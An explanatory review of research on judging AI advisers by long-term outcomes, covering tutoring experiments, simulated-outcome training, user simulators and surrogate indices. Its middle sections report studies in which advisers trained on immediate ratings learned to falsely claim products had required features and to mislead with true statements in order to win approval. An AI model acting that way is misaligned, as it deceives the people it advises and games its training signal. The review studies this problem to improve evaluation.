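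GPT Base may have lowered exam scores by teaching students wrong methods, or because students copied its answers instead of working through the problems. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. If wrong methods were the main cause, students should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT Base got wrong. Its errors in reasoning greatly reduced practice scores on those problems, but had no significant effect on scores on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues therefore think copying was the main cause. The students' most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer.

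Students who had used GPT Base did worse in the exam, but they did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. An evaluator who relied on practice scores or students' opinions would have approved both chatbots.

Students in this experiment took each exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the exams measured how well they did soon after losing the AI's help. The experiment didn't test what students remembered a month later, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of long-term harm. The gap could shrink if students with GPT Base caught up through homework, or grow if they kept copying answers all year.

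### Later experiments on withdrawing help

The problem remains with a newer model that gives correct answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people, some of whom had help from GPT-5. In the two experiments on fractions, the researchers gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem, so wrong answers probably don't explain any harm. After about ten minutes, they removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

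In the first experiment, people who previously had access to the AI solved 57% of these problems, compared with 73% for the control group. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11% for the control group. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so a skip is a sign that the person had stopped trying.

Part of the 16-point gap may have come from how the researchers chose which participants to exclude. They dropped people who solved fewer than three of the twelve earlier problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could reach three by using the AI's answers, so the AI group may have included more weak participants. In the second experiment, the researchers instead tested everyone before giving anyone the AI. They also gave the control group a panel of worked solutions and later removed it, so that both groups had something removed from the screen. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points, 71%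 against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

The smaller figure is the better estimate, and it still indicates harm after a very short period of help. Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern in their third experiment, on reading comprehension. But participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they had little reason to try once the AI was gone. Students facing an exam that counts might try harder.

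How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between the randomised groups. People who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, well above the control group, which suggests that these self-selected groups differed in motivation or in an ability that the pretest didn't capture.

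Hints can also produce learning gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an earlier experiment with 274 people, found a learning gain of 17% in mathematics for people who had help written by ChatGPT, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. GPT Tutor produced no such gain over its control group, perhaps because the Turkish students without AI still had textbooks and notes.

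A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found that the effect of AI on learning did not differ significantly between shorter and longer interventions. Long trials may still be needed, because the length of an intervention is different from the delay before the test. For example, a course can use AI for a whole term and test students on its last day. The meta-analysis also compared separate studies, which differ in many ways besides length. Testing the same people several times would show more directly whether effects fade or grow.

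### Combining a delay with a test without help

None of these experiments measured what people could do on their own weeks after losing an AI's help.

| Trial | Period of help | Last measurement | Access to the AI at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute conversation | Two to three weeks later | Not provided, but people could use other chatbots |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five daily conversations | Right after the last one | Just ended |
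| Cachia and colleagues | Six weeks | Week six | Yes |
| Bastani and colleagues | Part of each of four 90-minute sessions | End of each session | No |
| Liu and colleagues | About ten minutes | Immediately afterwards | No |

Testing people after a delay shows whether an effect lasts, and testing them without the AI shows whether they learned anything. An evaluator could do both by bringing people back after a month and randomly assigning half of the original AI group and half of the control group to work with the AI, while the rest work alone. Comparing the original groups among people now working alone would measure the lasting effect on skill. The same comparison among those working with the AI would indicate whether earlier experience had made them better at using it. But each comparison would use only half the participants, so the trial would need about twice as many people to be equally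 precise.

For some work, there is little reason to test people without a tool they will always have. A company that wants a letter translated, for example, doesn't need the employee to learn Spanish. Microsoft (2025), in a review of research on AI in formal education, distinguishes the needs of schools from those of industry, where early studies of language models mostly looked at productivity.

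But people who must check an AI's work need enough skill to notice its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues compare this to flying, where the US aviation regulator advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed. The doctors in the FDA's policy need this skill too, because they are supposed to review the software's advice independently. If using the software gradually weakens that skill, a test before release will overestimate the protection their review provides. Evaluators should therefore repeat the test after doctors have used the software for some months, and include cases in which its advice is wrong.

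For everyday personal advice, a fair comparison and a follow-up matter more than withdrawing the AI. Evaluators can't stop people from consulting other chatbots before the follow-up, but they can ask about it. Akbulut and colleagues did, and their results held up after they accounted for this use.

Follow-ups of a few weeks are also practical. AISI completed both rounds of its trial between 3 and 31 July, so a developer could run a similar one before releasing a model or soon afterwards. Some advice takes longer to judge. After three weeks, someone who asked about changing careers may have applied for a job or enrolled in a course, but it would be too early to tell whether the change worked out. The developer could keep contacting the same people, but the model might no longer be in use by the time the results came in. To judge the advice sooner, an evaluator has to simulate the later outcome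 or find an early result that reliably predicts it.

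## Advisers trained on simulated outcomes instead of instant ratings

Developers commonly train AI advisers on people's ratings of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, usually as soon as they have read them. The developer fits a reward model to predict these choices, then adjusts the adviser so that its answers score higher on that model. Following real people for weeks or years to see how the advice turned out would give better information but take too long for most training. A quicker method is to show the raters a simulated outcome before they choose.

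### Why an immediate rating can reward false advice

According to *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), training an adviser on immediate ratings rewards it for making people too optimistic as well as for giving better advice. The value of advice depends on what happens after someone acts on it, so a person who rates it immediately has to forecast the outcome. The adviser's answer influences that forecast, and an overly optimistic forecast can raise the rating.

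In one example, a shopper needs an 8K television, but none of the three on sale is 8K. The adviser has a table of each television's features, which the shopper can't see. An adviser trained on immediate ratings said that two of the televisions were 8K, while one trained on simulated outcomes correctly said that none were.

Liang and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. In simplified form, they are

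foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(a, s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(a, s)

where a is what the shopper does, s is a possible state of the world (such as "this television is 8K"), and U(a, s) is how good the result is for the shopper. The sums run over all possible states. The shopper's own probability for s after the conversation is b(s). The probability w(s) comes from a world model, a model that predicts outcomes.

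Suppose U is 1 for buying the cheapest suitable television, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable one. If a false answer makes the shopper 90% sure that a television is 8K, buying it has a foresight value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads the shopper to buy nothing, which is worth 0, so the false answer gets the better immediate rating. But a world model with access to the table gives the false answer a hindsight value of −1, so the honest answer rates higher in hindsight.

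This works only if the world model draws the outcome independently of the adviser's answer. If the world model received the conversation as input and treated the answer as true, it might also put the chance of 8K at 90%. The hindsight value would then be 0.8, and training would reward the false answer as before. Liang and colleagues leave the conversation out of the world model's input, so the adviser's answer can affect the simulated outcome only by changing what the shopper buys.

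Training can still favour the honest answer when the world model makes some mistakes. If the model wrongly simulates an 8K television 30% of the time, the false answer has a hindsight value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still worse than the honest answer's. If it is wrong more than half the time, training favours the false answer. An independent draw prevents the adviser from corrupting the simulation, but it doesn't remove the world model's own bias. For example, a world model that was too optimistic about share prices would train a pension adviser to recommend too many shares.

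### How the training works

The researchers call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. For the shopping adviser, it has six steps:

1. A program picks one of ten product categories and creates three options, each with a price and eight features. It gives the shopper a feature that the product must have.
2. The adviser answers questions from the shopper, a role played by a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B.
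3. The shopper buys one of the options or nothing.
4. The world model reveals the outcome. With "partial hindsight", the shopper learns only whether the product they bought has the required feature. With "oracle hindsight", the shopper gets the full information.
5. The shopper compares the service with that of another store's adviser and picks the better one.
6. The researchers collect 10,000 of these comparisons and train the adviser to give the kind of answer that the shopper preferred.

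For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the adviser without revealing any outcomes. This copy represents ordinary RLHF, although its ratings also came from a language model rather than people.

The researchers checked whether the simulated shopper was a good substitute for a person. In all ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the model preferred the same store as the majority, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of disagreement with the majority could still be as high as about 26%. Shopping for one required feature is also much easier to imitate than choosing a career.

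Liang and colleagues evaluated the advice by its "true utility". This is −1 if the shopper buys a product without the required feature and 0 if they buy nothing. If they buy a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid.

In another example, a shopper wants an 8K television. Two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, and the listing for a third, at $1,010, doesn't give its resolution. If the third isn't 8K, buying it scores −1, buying the $1,438 television scores 1, and buying the $1,860 one scores 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77. The adviser trained on immediate ratings recommended the $1,010 television and falsely described it as 8K. The adviser trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 one.

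### Results with simulated shoppers and with people

With simulated shoppers, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction with the advice but made the advice much worse. For one adviser, built on Llama-2-7b, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Because no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of shoppers must have bought something unsuitable. When the adviser was trained with partial hindsight instead, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the researchers replaced the large world model with Llama-2-7b itself, so a weaker simulator retained most of the benefit. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility for restaurant and course advisers.

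Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to play the shopper in one of ten scenarios. They randomly assigned half to an adviser trained on immediate ratings and half to one trained with partial hindsight, both built on Llama-3-8b. Participants chose which questions to ask and received answers that the advisers had generated beforehand. After deciding what to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product had the required feature, and everyone gave a hindsight rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

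| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An evaluator with only the immediate ratings could not have told which adviser was better. The gap of 0.05 is well within the margin of error, and it favours the worse adviser. Collecting more immediate ratings would not have helped, because they measure satisfaction rather than true utility. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the adviser trained on simulated outcomes, but not for the adviser trained on immediate ratings. People's satisfaction was therefore informative only when the adviser was fairly honest, which an evaluator would not know in advance.

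This is strong evidence that seeing the outcome changes how people judge advice, but it doesn't test whether a model can predict distant outcomes. The outcome was already in the product table, and participants saw it within a session of about five minutes. They also spent none of their own money and were given their requirement. The AISI trial, by contrast, had real problems and a real delay, but no training on the results.

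Another weakness of partial hindsight is that it covers only the option the user chose. In one example, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Suitable machines cost $950 and $770, but the adviser trained with partial hindsight called the $950 machine the only suitable one. The shopper would have been satisfied, because the machine did have adjustable racks, and would never have learned about the cheaper one. Real outcomes have the same limitation. Someone who takes a career adviser's suggestion finds out how that career goes, but not how the alternatives would have gone.

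### Later evidence about immediate ratings

In a follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how the same models misled shoppers. They varied what the adviser knew about the cheapest product and used a language model to classify its claims. Before training, the adviser claimed that the product had the required feature in 11.8% of cases where it knew the feature was missing, and in 20.9% of cases where it had no information. After training on immediate ratings, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%.

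The researchers estimated the adviser's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They found that training had mostly weakened the link between those beliefs and its claims, so the adviser had not simply become worse at reading the product information. Training also raised the estimated loss of utility from paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, from 0.49 to 0.89. For example, an adviser might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. An evaluator who only checked whether each statement was accurate would miss this kind of harm.

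The follow-up came from the same team and used the same models, so it isn't an independent replication. *RLHS* first appeared at a workshop in 2024, and its latest version, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), came out in July 2026 with the same three kinds of adviser. Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b date from 2023 and 2024 and are tiny by current standards, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often current advisers mislead people. But the incentive to mislead doesn't depend on a model's size, and a more capable adviser might mislead people more convincingly.

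Evidence from real users also suggests that immediate approval can be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

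In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also found users who had sent AI-written messages and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". But people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. They therefore measured the potential for harm much better than harm itself. Some users may have wanted the AI to decide for them.

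### How far ahead a simulation has to go

Showing raters what happens soon after a decision is not enough if the important results come later. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches the ideal as the simulation covers more steps, under the assumption that raters mostly choose the option with the higher total reward. If the simulation covers N steps, the remaining error is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

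where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a step. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to N = 0.

If each step is a year, a three-year simulation can miss up to 66% of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice at γ = 0.9, and up to 96% at γ = 0.99. Covering thirty years reduces these figures to about 4% and 73%. For someone who cares almost as much about retirement as about next year, a short simulation of pension advice could miss most of what matters. The proof also assumes that the simulated outcomes are accurate, which is harder to achieve the further ahead the simulation runs.

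### Projecting how advice affects a society

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, attempt a much more ambitious simulation, which projects how advice could affect a society over days, months and years. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model answers a user's request.
2. A second model, which can be a copy of the first, lists events that could follow if someone acted on the answer, then events that could follow from those, and so on. It labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and estimates whether it would happen within days, months or years.
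3. The search stops at a fixed depth or when every new event is unlikely. The program then selects the most likely and severe events.
4. A model identifies groups that these events would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities, and describes how they would be affected.
5. The first model uses these descriptions to rewrite its answer.

Developers can also train a model to prefer the rewritten answers, which avoids running the simulation for every request.

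Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 requests from each of three safety benchmarks. GPT-4o compared the rewritten answers with answers from three other methods, such as having several models debate. When an "uncensored" 13-billion-parameter version of the Vicuna model wrote the answers, GPT-4o preferred the rewritten ones in 52% to 95% of comparisons and the competing ones in 1% to 31%. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and did the projecting, the smallest lead was 50% to 39%, which could easily be due to chance with only 100 requests.

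These results provide little evidence about long-term foresight. The largest gains were on AdvBench, a benchmark of openly harmful requests, which a model can refuse without predicting effects years later. The method did worst on a benchmark where some requests hide their harmful purpose in long stories.

Sun and colleagues also made a more relevant test, with 100 prompts that look harmless but whose answers could lead to harm if someone acted on them. The prompts cover areas such as education, work and relationships. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, and a human annotator checked them. The researchers report that their method improved recognition of indirect harm by more than 20%.

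However, the way they labelled the prompts favours their method. A language model first suggested possible long-term consequences for each prompt. Annotators then used these suggestions and their own knowledge to decide whether the reasoning led to a plausible harm and assign the final label. A method that also generates chains of consequences is likely to agree with these labels. Nobody observed what happened after a person followed the advice, so the test measures agreement about which harms seem plausible.

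The paper's only comparison with real events is a single case based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The user asked for software that would detect an emissions test and temporarily adjust the engine to pass it. The original answer offered a step-by-step approach. The simulation projected official investigations and a public outcry, and the rewritten answer advised against the plan. Sun and colleagues removed names and dates to keep the model from recalling the scandal, but it became public in 2015, and a model could recognise the details without the name Volkswagen. A stronger test would use many decisions made after the model's training data ended, including some that turned out well so that it could also measure false alarms.

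The simulation's mistakes are also concentrated in its most important part, the causal links between events. Of the errors the researchers classified in the projected events, 71.6% were cases where one event did not plausibly lead to the next. This is a share of the errors, so it doesn't measure how often the projections were wrong. But even occasional errors add up over a long chain. If each link has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of five links has a 33% chance of being entirely right.

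### Why a shop is easier to simulate than a society

An evaluator can check a simulated purchase against the product table on the same day. If a simulation projects unemployment ten years after a policy, the evaluator has to wait ten years to check the projection. Even then, the policy's effect would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

Sun and colleagues' method also doesn't meet Liang and colleagues' independence condition, because its simulator projects consequences from the full answer, including any reassuring language. If developers rewarded an adviser for mild projected consequences, it could learn to word risky advice so that the projection looked better. Sun and colleagues don't train on such a score directly, which limits the problem. Developers could also give the simulator only a neutral description of what the person would do, without the adviser's reasons.

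### Comparing simulated people with real people

Both methods use language models to predict how people will react. These predictions can be tested now, unlike a projection of society in ten years, and tests so far have had mixed results.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. Both groups played customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, served by the same AI agent. The researchers combined similarity in behaviour, task success and ratings into a score out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

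Simulated customers were more cooperative than real ones. They gave all their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent was more successful with them than with people. Their ratings were also too favourable. GPT-5.1, for example, overestimated people's overall rating by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, so progress in AI won't necessarily solve this problem.

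Generous ratings may distort Liang and colleagues' training less, because their simulated shopper compares two services instead of scoring one. Overrating both services equally doesn't change which one the simulator prefers, but overrating confident or friendly answers can.

A simulator can also be less accurate for some people than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An adviser trained on such simulations might therefore serve these groups worse, even if its average results looked good.

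Simulated people may also react to the wrong features of advice. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) examines models that play students with a particular misconception. A realistic student should respond better to feedback that addresses that misconception than to feedback about a different one, but the simulated students responded almost equally to both. If simulated clients behaved the same way, training would do little to teach an adviser to address a client's actual problem.

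Researchers can improve simulators by comparing them with real behaviour. In *OdysSim* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate people outperformed the best earlier specialised model on 22 of 23 benchmarks. At one stage, training on a language model's judgements made its replies short and generic. The researchers fixed this by changing the scoring and, on one benchmark, rewarding similarity to what people had actually written. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a related method that simulates a conversation, compares it with the real one and uses the differences to improve the description of the user. Both methods depend on records of what real people did. Such records are plentiful for conversations, but few cover the decades after someone takes advice.

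Training in a simulation can work better than training in the real environment when the results are easy to check. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) reports that an agent trained in a simulated office scored 64.7 on tasks involving two applications, compared with 60.8 for an agent trained in the original environment. On tasks with three applications, the scores were 34.5 and 28.6. The simulation explained mistakes in more detail, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Because both agents were tested on the same benchmark, the researchers could confirm that the simulated training had worked.

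Simulating whole societies also has some support. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes it as promising and cites earlier work in which groups of simulated people showed collective behaviour. But a simulated society's behaviour can be complex and believable without predicting what a real society would do.

Before using a simulator to train advisers, developers could give it the conversations from a real follow-up trial like AISI's and have it predict each participant's well-being three weeks later. They would need a new trial, because the simulator's training data may include the published results. Even if the simulator passed, it would have been tested only on effects that appear within three weeks, so developers would still need other evidence before using it to train a pension adviser.

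## Predicting late outcomes from early ones: job training and heart drugs

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that evaluators use in place of a late one. Cancer researchers, for example, often measure whether a drug shrinks tumours, because it can take years to find out whether patients live longer. Unlike a simulated outcome, a surrogate really happens to the people in the study, but it may not predict the result that matters to them.

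### How a surrogate index works

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating a treatment's late effect from early measurements. The method combines two datasets. One comes from an experiment that shows how the treatment changes the early measurements but is too recent to show the late outcome. The other contains older records that link the same early measurements to the late outcome. These records don't have to show who received the treatment.

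Suppose a developer randomly gives half of a group of savers an AI adviser. After three months, 60% of those with the adviser are keeping to a savings plan, compared with 40% of those without it. In older records, people who kept to such a plan for three months had average savings of 10,000 after five years, and those who didn't had 4,000. The predicted averages are

with the adviser: 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 4,000 = 7,600

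without the adviser: 0.4 × 10,000 + 0.6 × 4,000 = 6,400

The estimated gain is 1,200, which is the 0.2 difference in keeping to the plan times the 6,000 difference in savings. The developer gets this estimate after three months instead of five years.

In general, let W be 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for the others, S their early measurements, X what the researchers knew about them beforehand, and Y the late outcome. The surrogate index is the average late outcome in the older records for people with the same S and X:

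μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The researchers calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. If they assigned the treatment at random, the estimated effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group. When the late outcome depends linearly on a single early measurement, this simplifies to γ × (S̄₁ − S̄₀), where S̄₁ and S̄₀ are the average early measurements in the treated and control groups, and γ is the regression coefficient from the older records. With several early measurements, each difference is multiplied by its own coefficient, and the estimate is the sum of these products.

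The estimate is correct under three assumptions, in which ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and | means "among people with the same":

1. **Unconfoundedness:** W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X in the experiment, where 1 and 0 mark a person's results with and without the treatment. People who receive the treatment would not have done better or worse anyway. Random assignment ensures this.
2. **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X in the experiment. For someone whose early measurements are known, learning whether they had the treatment doesn't improve the prediction of the late outcome.
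3. **Comparability:** P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P is the dataset a person belongs to. People with the same early measurements have the same late outcomes, on average and in their spread, in the experiment and in the older records.

The developer can't test surrogacy or comparability with these two datasets, because the experiment has no late outcomes yet and the older records don't show who was treated. The estimate could therefore be wrong even if the experiment is large and carefully randomised.

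### How the savings estimate can fail

Suppose the adviser keeps people in the plan by recommending a fund that is too risky. The fund rises during the first three months, so people keep paying in, but later losses leave them with an average of 7,000 instead of 10,000. The true average with the adviser is 0.6 × 7,000 + 0.4 × 4,000 = 5,800, which is 600 less than without it. The surrogate index still gives a gain of 1,200, because it uses only the share of people who kept to the plan.

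Surrogacy fails here because, among people who kept to the plan, those with the adviser end up with less money than those without one. Comparability also fails, because the savers in the older records held safer funds.

The estimate can also be wrong when the adviser recommends nothing risky. People who keep to a savings plan tend to have steadier jobs, so the plan may have caused only part of the 6,000 difference in the older records. If it caused half, persuading more people to keep to it gains 600 on average, not 1,200. Athey and colleagues point out that this also violates surrogacy, even if the adviser affects savings only through the plan.

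Using several early measurements can reduce these errors. Athey and colleagues give the example of a misleading advertisement that attracts clicks but no purchases. An evaluator who also measures how long people stay on the seller's website is less likely to mistake the clicks for interest. An evaluator of the savings adviser could also measure how risky each person's fund is. But the older records would have to include people with similar funds, over a period that included a crash.

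An evaluator can also calculate how large a hidden effect would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose comparability holds, and the adviser changes the savings of people with the same early result by at most c in either direction. With equal groups, Athey and colleagues' bounds put the true gain within 0.96c of the estimated 1,200. (The 0.96 is 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.5², because 60% of those who kept to the plan and 40% of those who didn't had the adviser.) The gain is certain to be positive only if c is below 1,250. If there is no limit on c or on the outcome, the data are compatible with a gain or loss of any size.

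### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a 1980s California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. The research organisation MDRC had evaluated it in a randomised trial, and nine years of data were available for four places. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in the control group.

The researchers treated Riverside as the recent experiment and set aside its late outcomes. Their older records covered 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, but left out who had been in the programme. They predicted Riverside's nine-year results from people's employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters, and compared the predictions with the actual results.

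Over the full 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2). The estimates below are also in percentage points.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index's estimate for all 36 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

After six quarters, the surrogate index was already close to the final result, which came seven and a half years later. It did about as well for earnings, estimating a gain of $239 a quarter against a measured $249. Estimates that assumed the early effect would last would have been much too high, at 11.7 points and $327, because the programme's effect faded. The surrogate index allowed for the fading by using what later happened to people with similar early records in the other three places.

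The test was easier than it may seem, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. An effect of 11.7 points over six of 36 quarters adds about 2 points to the average, so almost a third of the 6.4 had already been observed. The close match is also partly luck. With all 36 quarters, the method should reproduce the measured effect exactly, but the published estimate is 5.8, so a difference of half a point between two of these estimates means little.

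An evaluator at the time also would not have known that six quarters were enough. After three quarters, the estimate was 4.2 with a standard error of 0.4, so the 95% interval, about 3.4 to 5.0, excluded the true effect. The standard error measures only chance variation in the samples, so an evaluator can't use it to detect a wrong assumption.

Athey and colleagues had the late outcomes, so they could test the assumptions directly. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that surrogacy failed. Comparability did fail. People in Riverside had an employment rate 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with similar early records. Such a gap cancels out if it is the same for the treated and control groups, which may be why the estimate was still good. Without assuming surrogacy, the possible effect ranged from −18.6 to 12.4 points, so the estimate's useful precision came almost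 entirely from that assumption.

Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices whose predictions have matched late results in several studies. This is sensible because one successful prediction about a job programme is only weak evidence that the method will work for the next programme, and almost no evidence that it will work for pension advice.

### Heart drugs that improved the early measure and increased deaths

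Some survivors of a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, which are a risk factor for sudden death. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible mechanism. Extra beats occur when the heart contracts before it has filled, and they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood effectively. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

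The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and checked their heart recordings. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). The researchers then randomly assigned only these patients to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

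Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo, which is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

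Everyone who continued with a drug had already shown the desired change in the surrogate, so the extra deaths can't be explained by the drugs failing to suppress the extra beats at the start. Both drugs would have looked successful in a study that measured only heartbeats, and a larger study of the same kind would have produced stronger evidence for the wrong answer. In Athey and colleagues' terms, surrogacy failed because the drugs affected survival in a way that the heartbeat count did not capture.

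The job-training estimate had an advantage because early and later employment are the same kind of outcome, whereas extra heartbeats and death are not. The heart-drug trial showed the harm within months because it counted deaths and the harm appeared quickly. Evaluators of advice should likewise look for early cases of the late outcome itself, such as savers who have already lost money, as well as signs that people are following the advice.

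People can also apply a late result too broadly. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarring and a continuing lack of blood supply in these patients' hearts. It argues that guidelines later extended the warning to other heart conditions, and to a related drug, without relevant data. According to the original report, it was unknown whether the results applied to other patients.

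### Early measures on online platforms

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on a website or app, provide more evidence than any other software on how well early measures predict later outcomes. Companies can randomly assign users to different versions and compare short-term results with long-term ones.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested the surrogate index on 200 experiments at Netflix. They used data from each member's first 14 days to predict a daily average over 63 days. Of the changes they would have approved using the index, 79% also had a significant positive effect in the 63-day data. They would have approved 65% of all the changes with such an effect, and none whose 63-day effect was significantly negative.

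The headline result, that the two methods agreed about 95% of the time, is less impressive because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that never found an effect would have agreed about 79% of the time. The 95% figure also seems slightly too high. About 86.5% of the 14-day results were not significant, so the two methods could have agreed at most about 92.5% of the time.

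Zhang and colleagues argue that missing some good changes is acceptable, because a company that uses two-week tests could run up to four times as many tests. This argument makes sense for film recommendations but is less convincing for medical or financial advice, where approving one harmful change could do more harm than missing several good ones.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought effects rarely change from positive to negative over time, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting papers. They also found that it is often hard to find a better predictor of a late outcome than the same outcome measured early.

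The exceptions are relevant to advice because many involve quality. When Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When it sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the service than the control group at first, but more after a year.

Companies also tend to stop experiments that go badly, so they have less evidence about how the effects of harmful changes develop over time. The experts agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments. Comparing users who happened to behave differently is a poor substitute. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, such comparisons often gave biased estimates, some in the wrong direction.

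Even these long experiments mostly measure activity or revenue. A surrogate that accurately predicts how much someone will watch in two months doesn't show whether watching is good for them.

### Early measures for AI assistants

The evidence for AI assistants is even thinner. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training an assistant on "Love Reactions", which users can give to its replies. These reactions correlate with whether people continue to use the service. Across ten updates to the assistant, predicted and actual reaction rates had a correlation of 0.95. This shows that the developers could predict the reactions, but not that the reactions predict any benefit to users. According to the paper, a model rewarded only for these reactions would put too much weight on a positive tone.

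*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found another early sign of continued use. People who varied their wording more in their first few sessions kept using a chatbot for longer. The researchers didn't assign anyone to vary their wording, so curiosity may explain both the varied wording and the longer use.

Continued use may not be good for people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being. If this use lowered their well-being, a developer that judged its model by how many users stayed would be counting harmful use as success. But most participants did not return for the second survey, and people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more.

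*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) summarises a four-week trial that illustrates this difficulty. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation and found no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so they couldn't tell whether heavier use was the cause.

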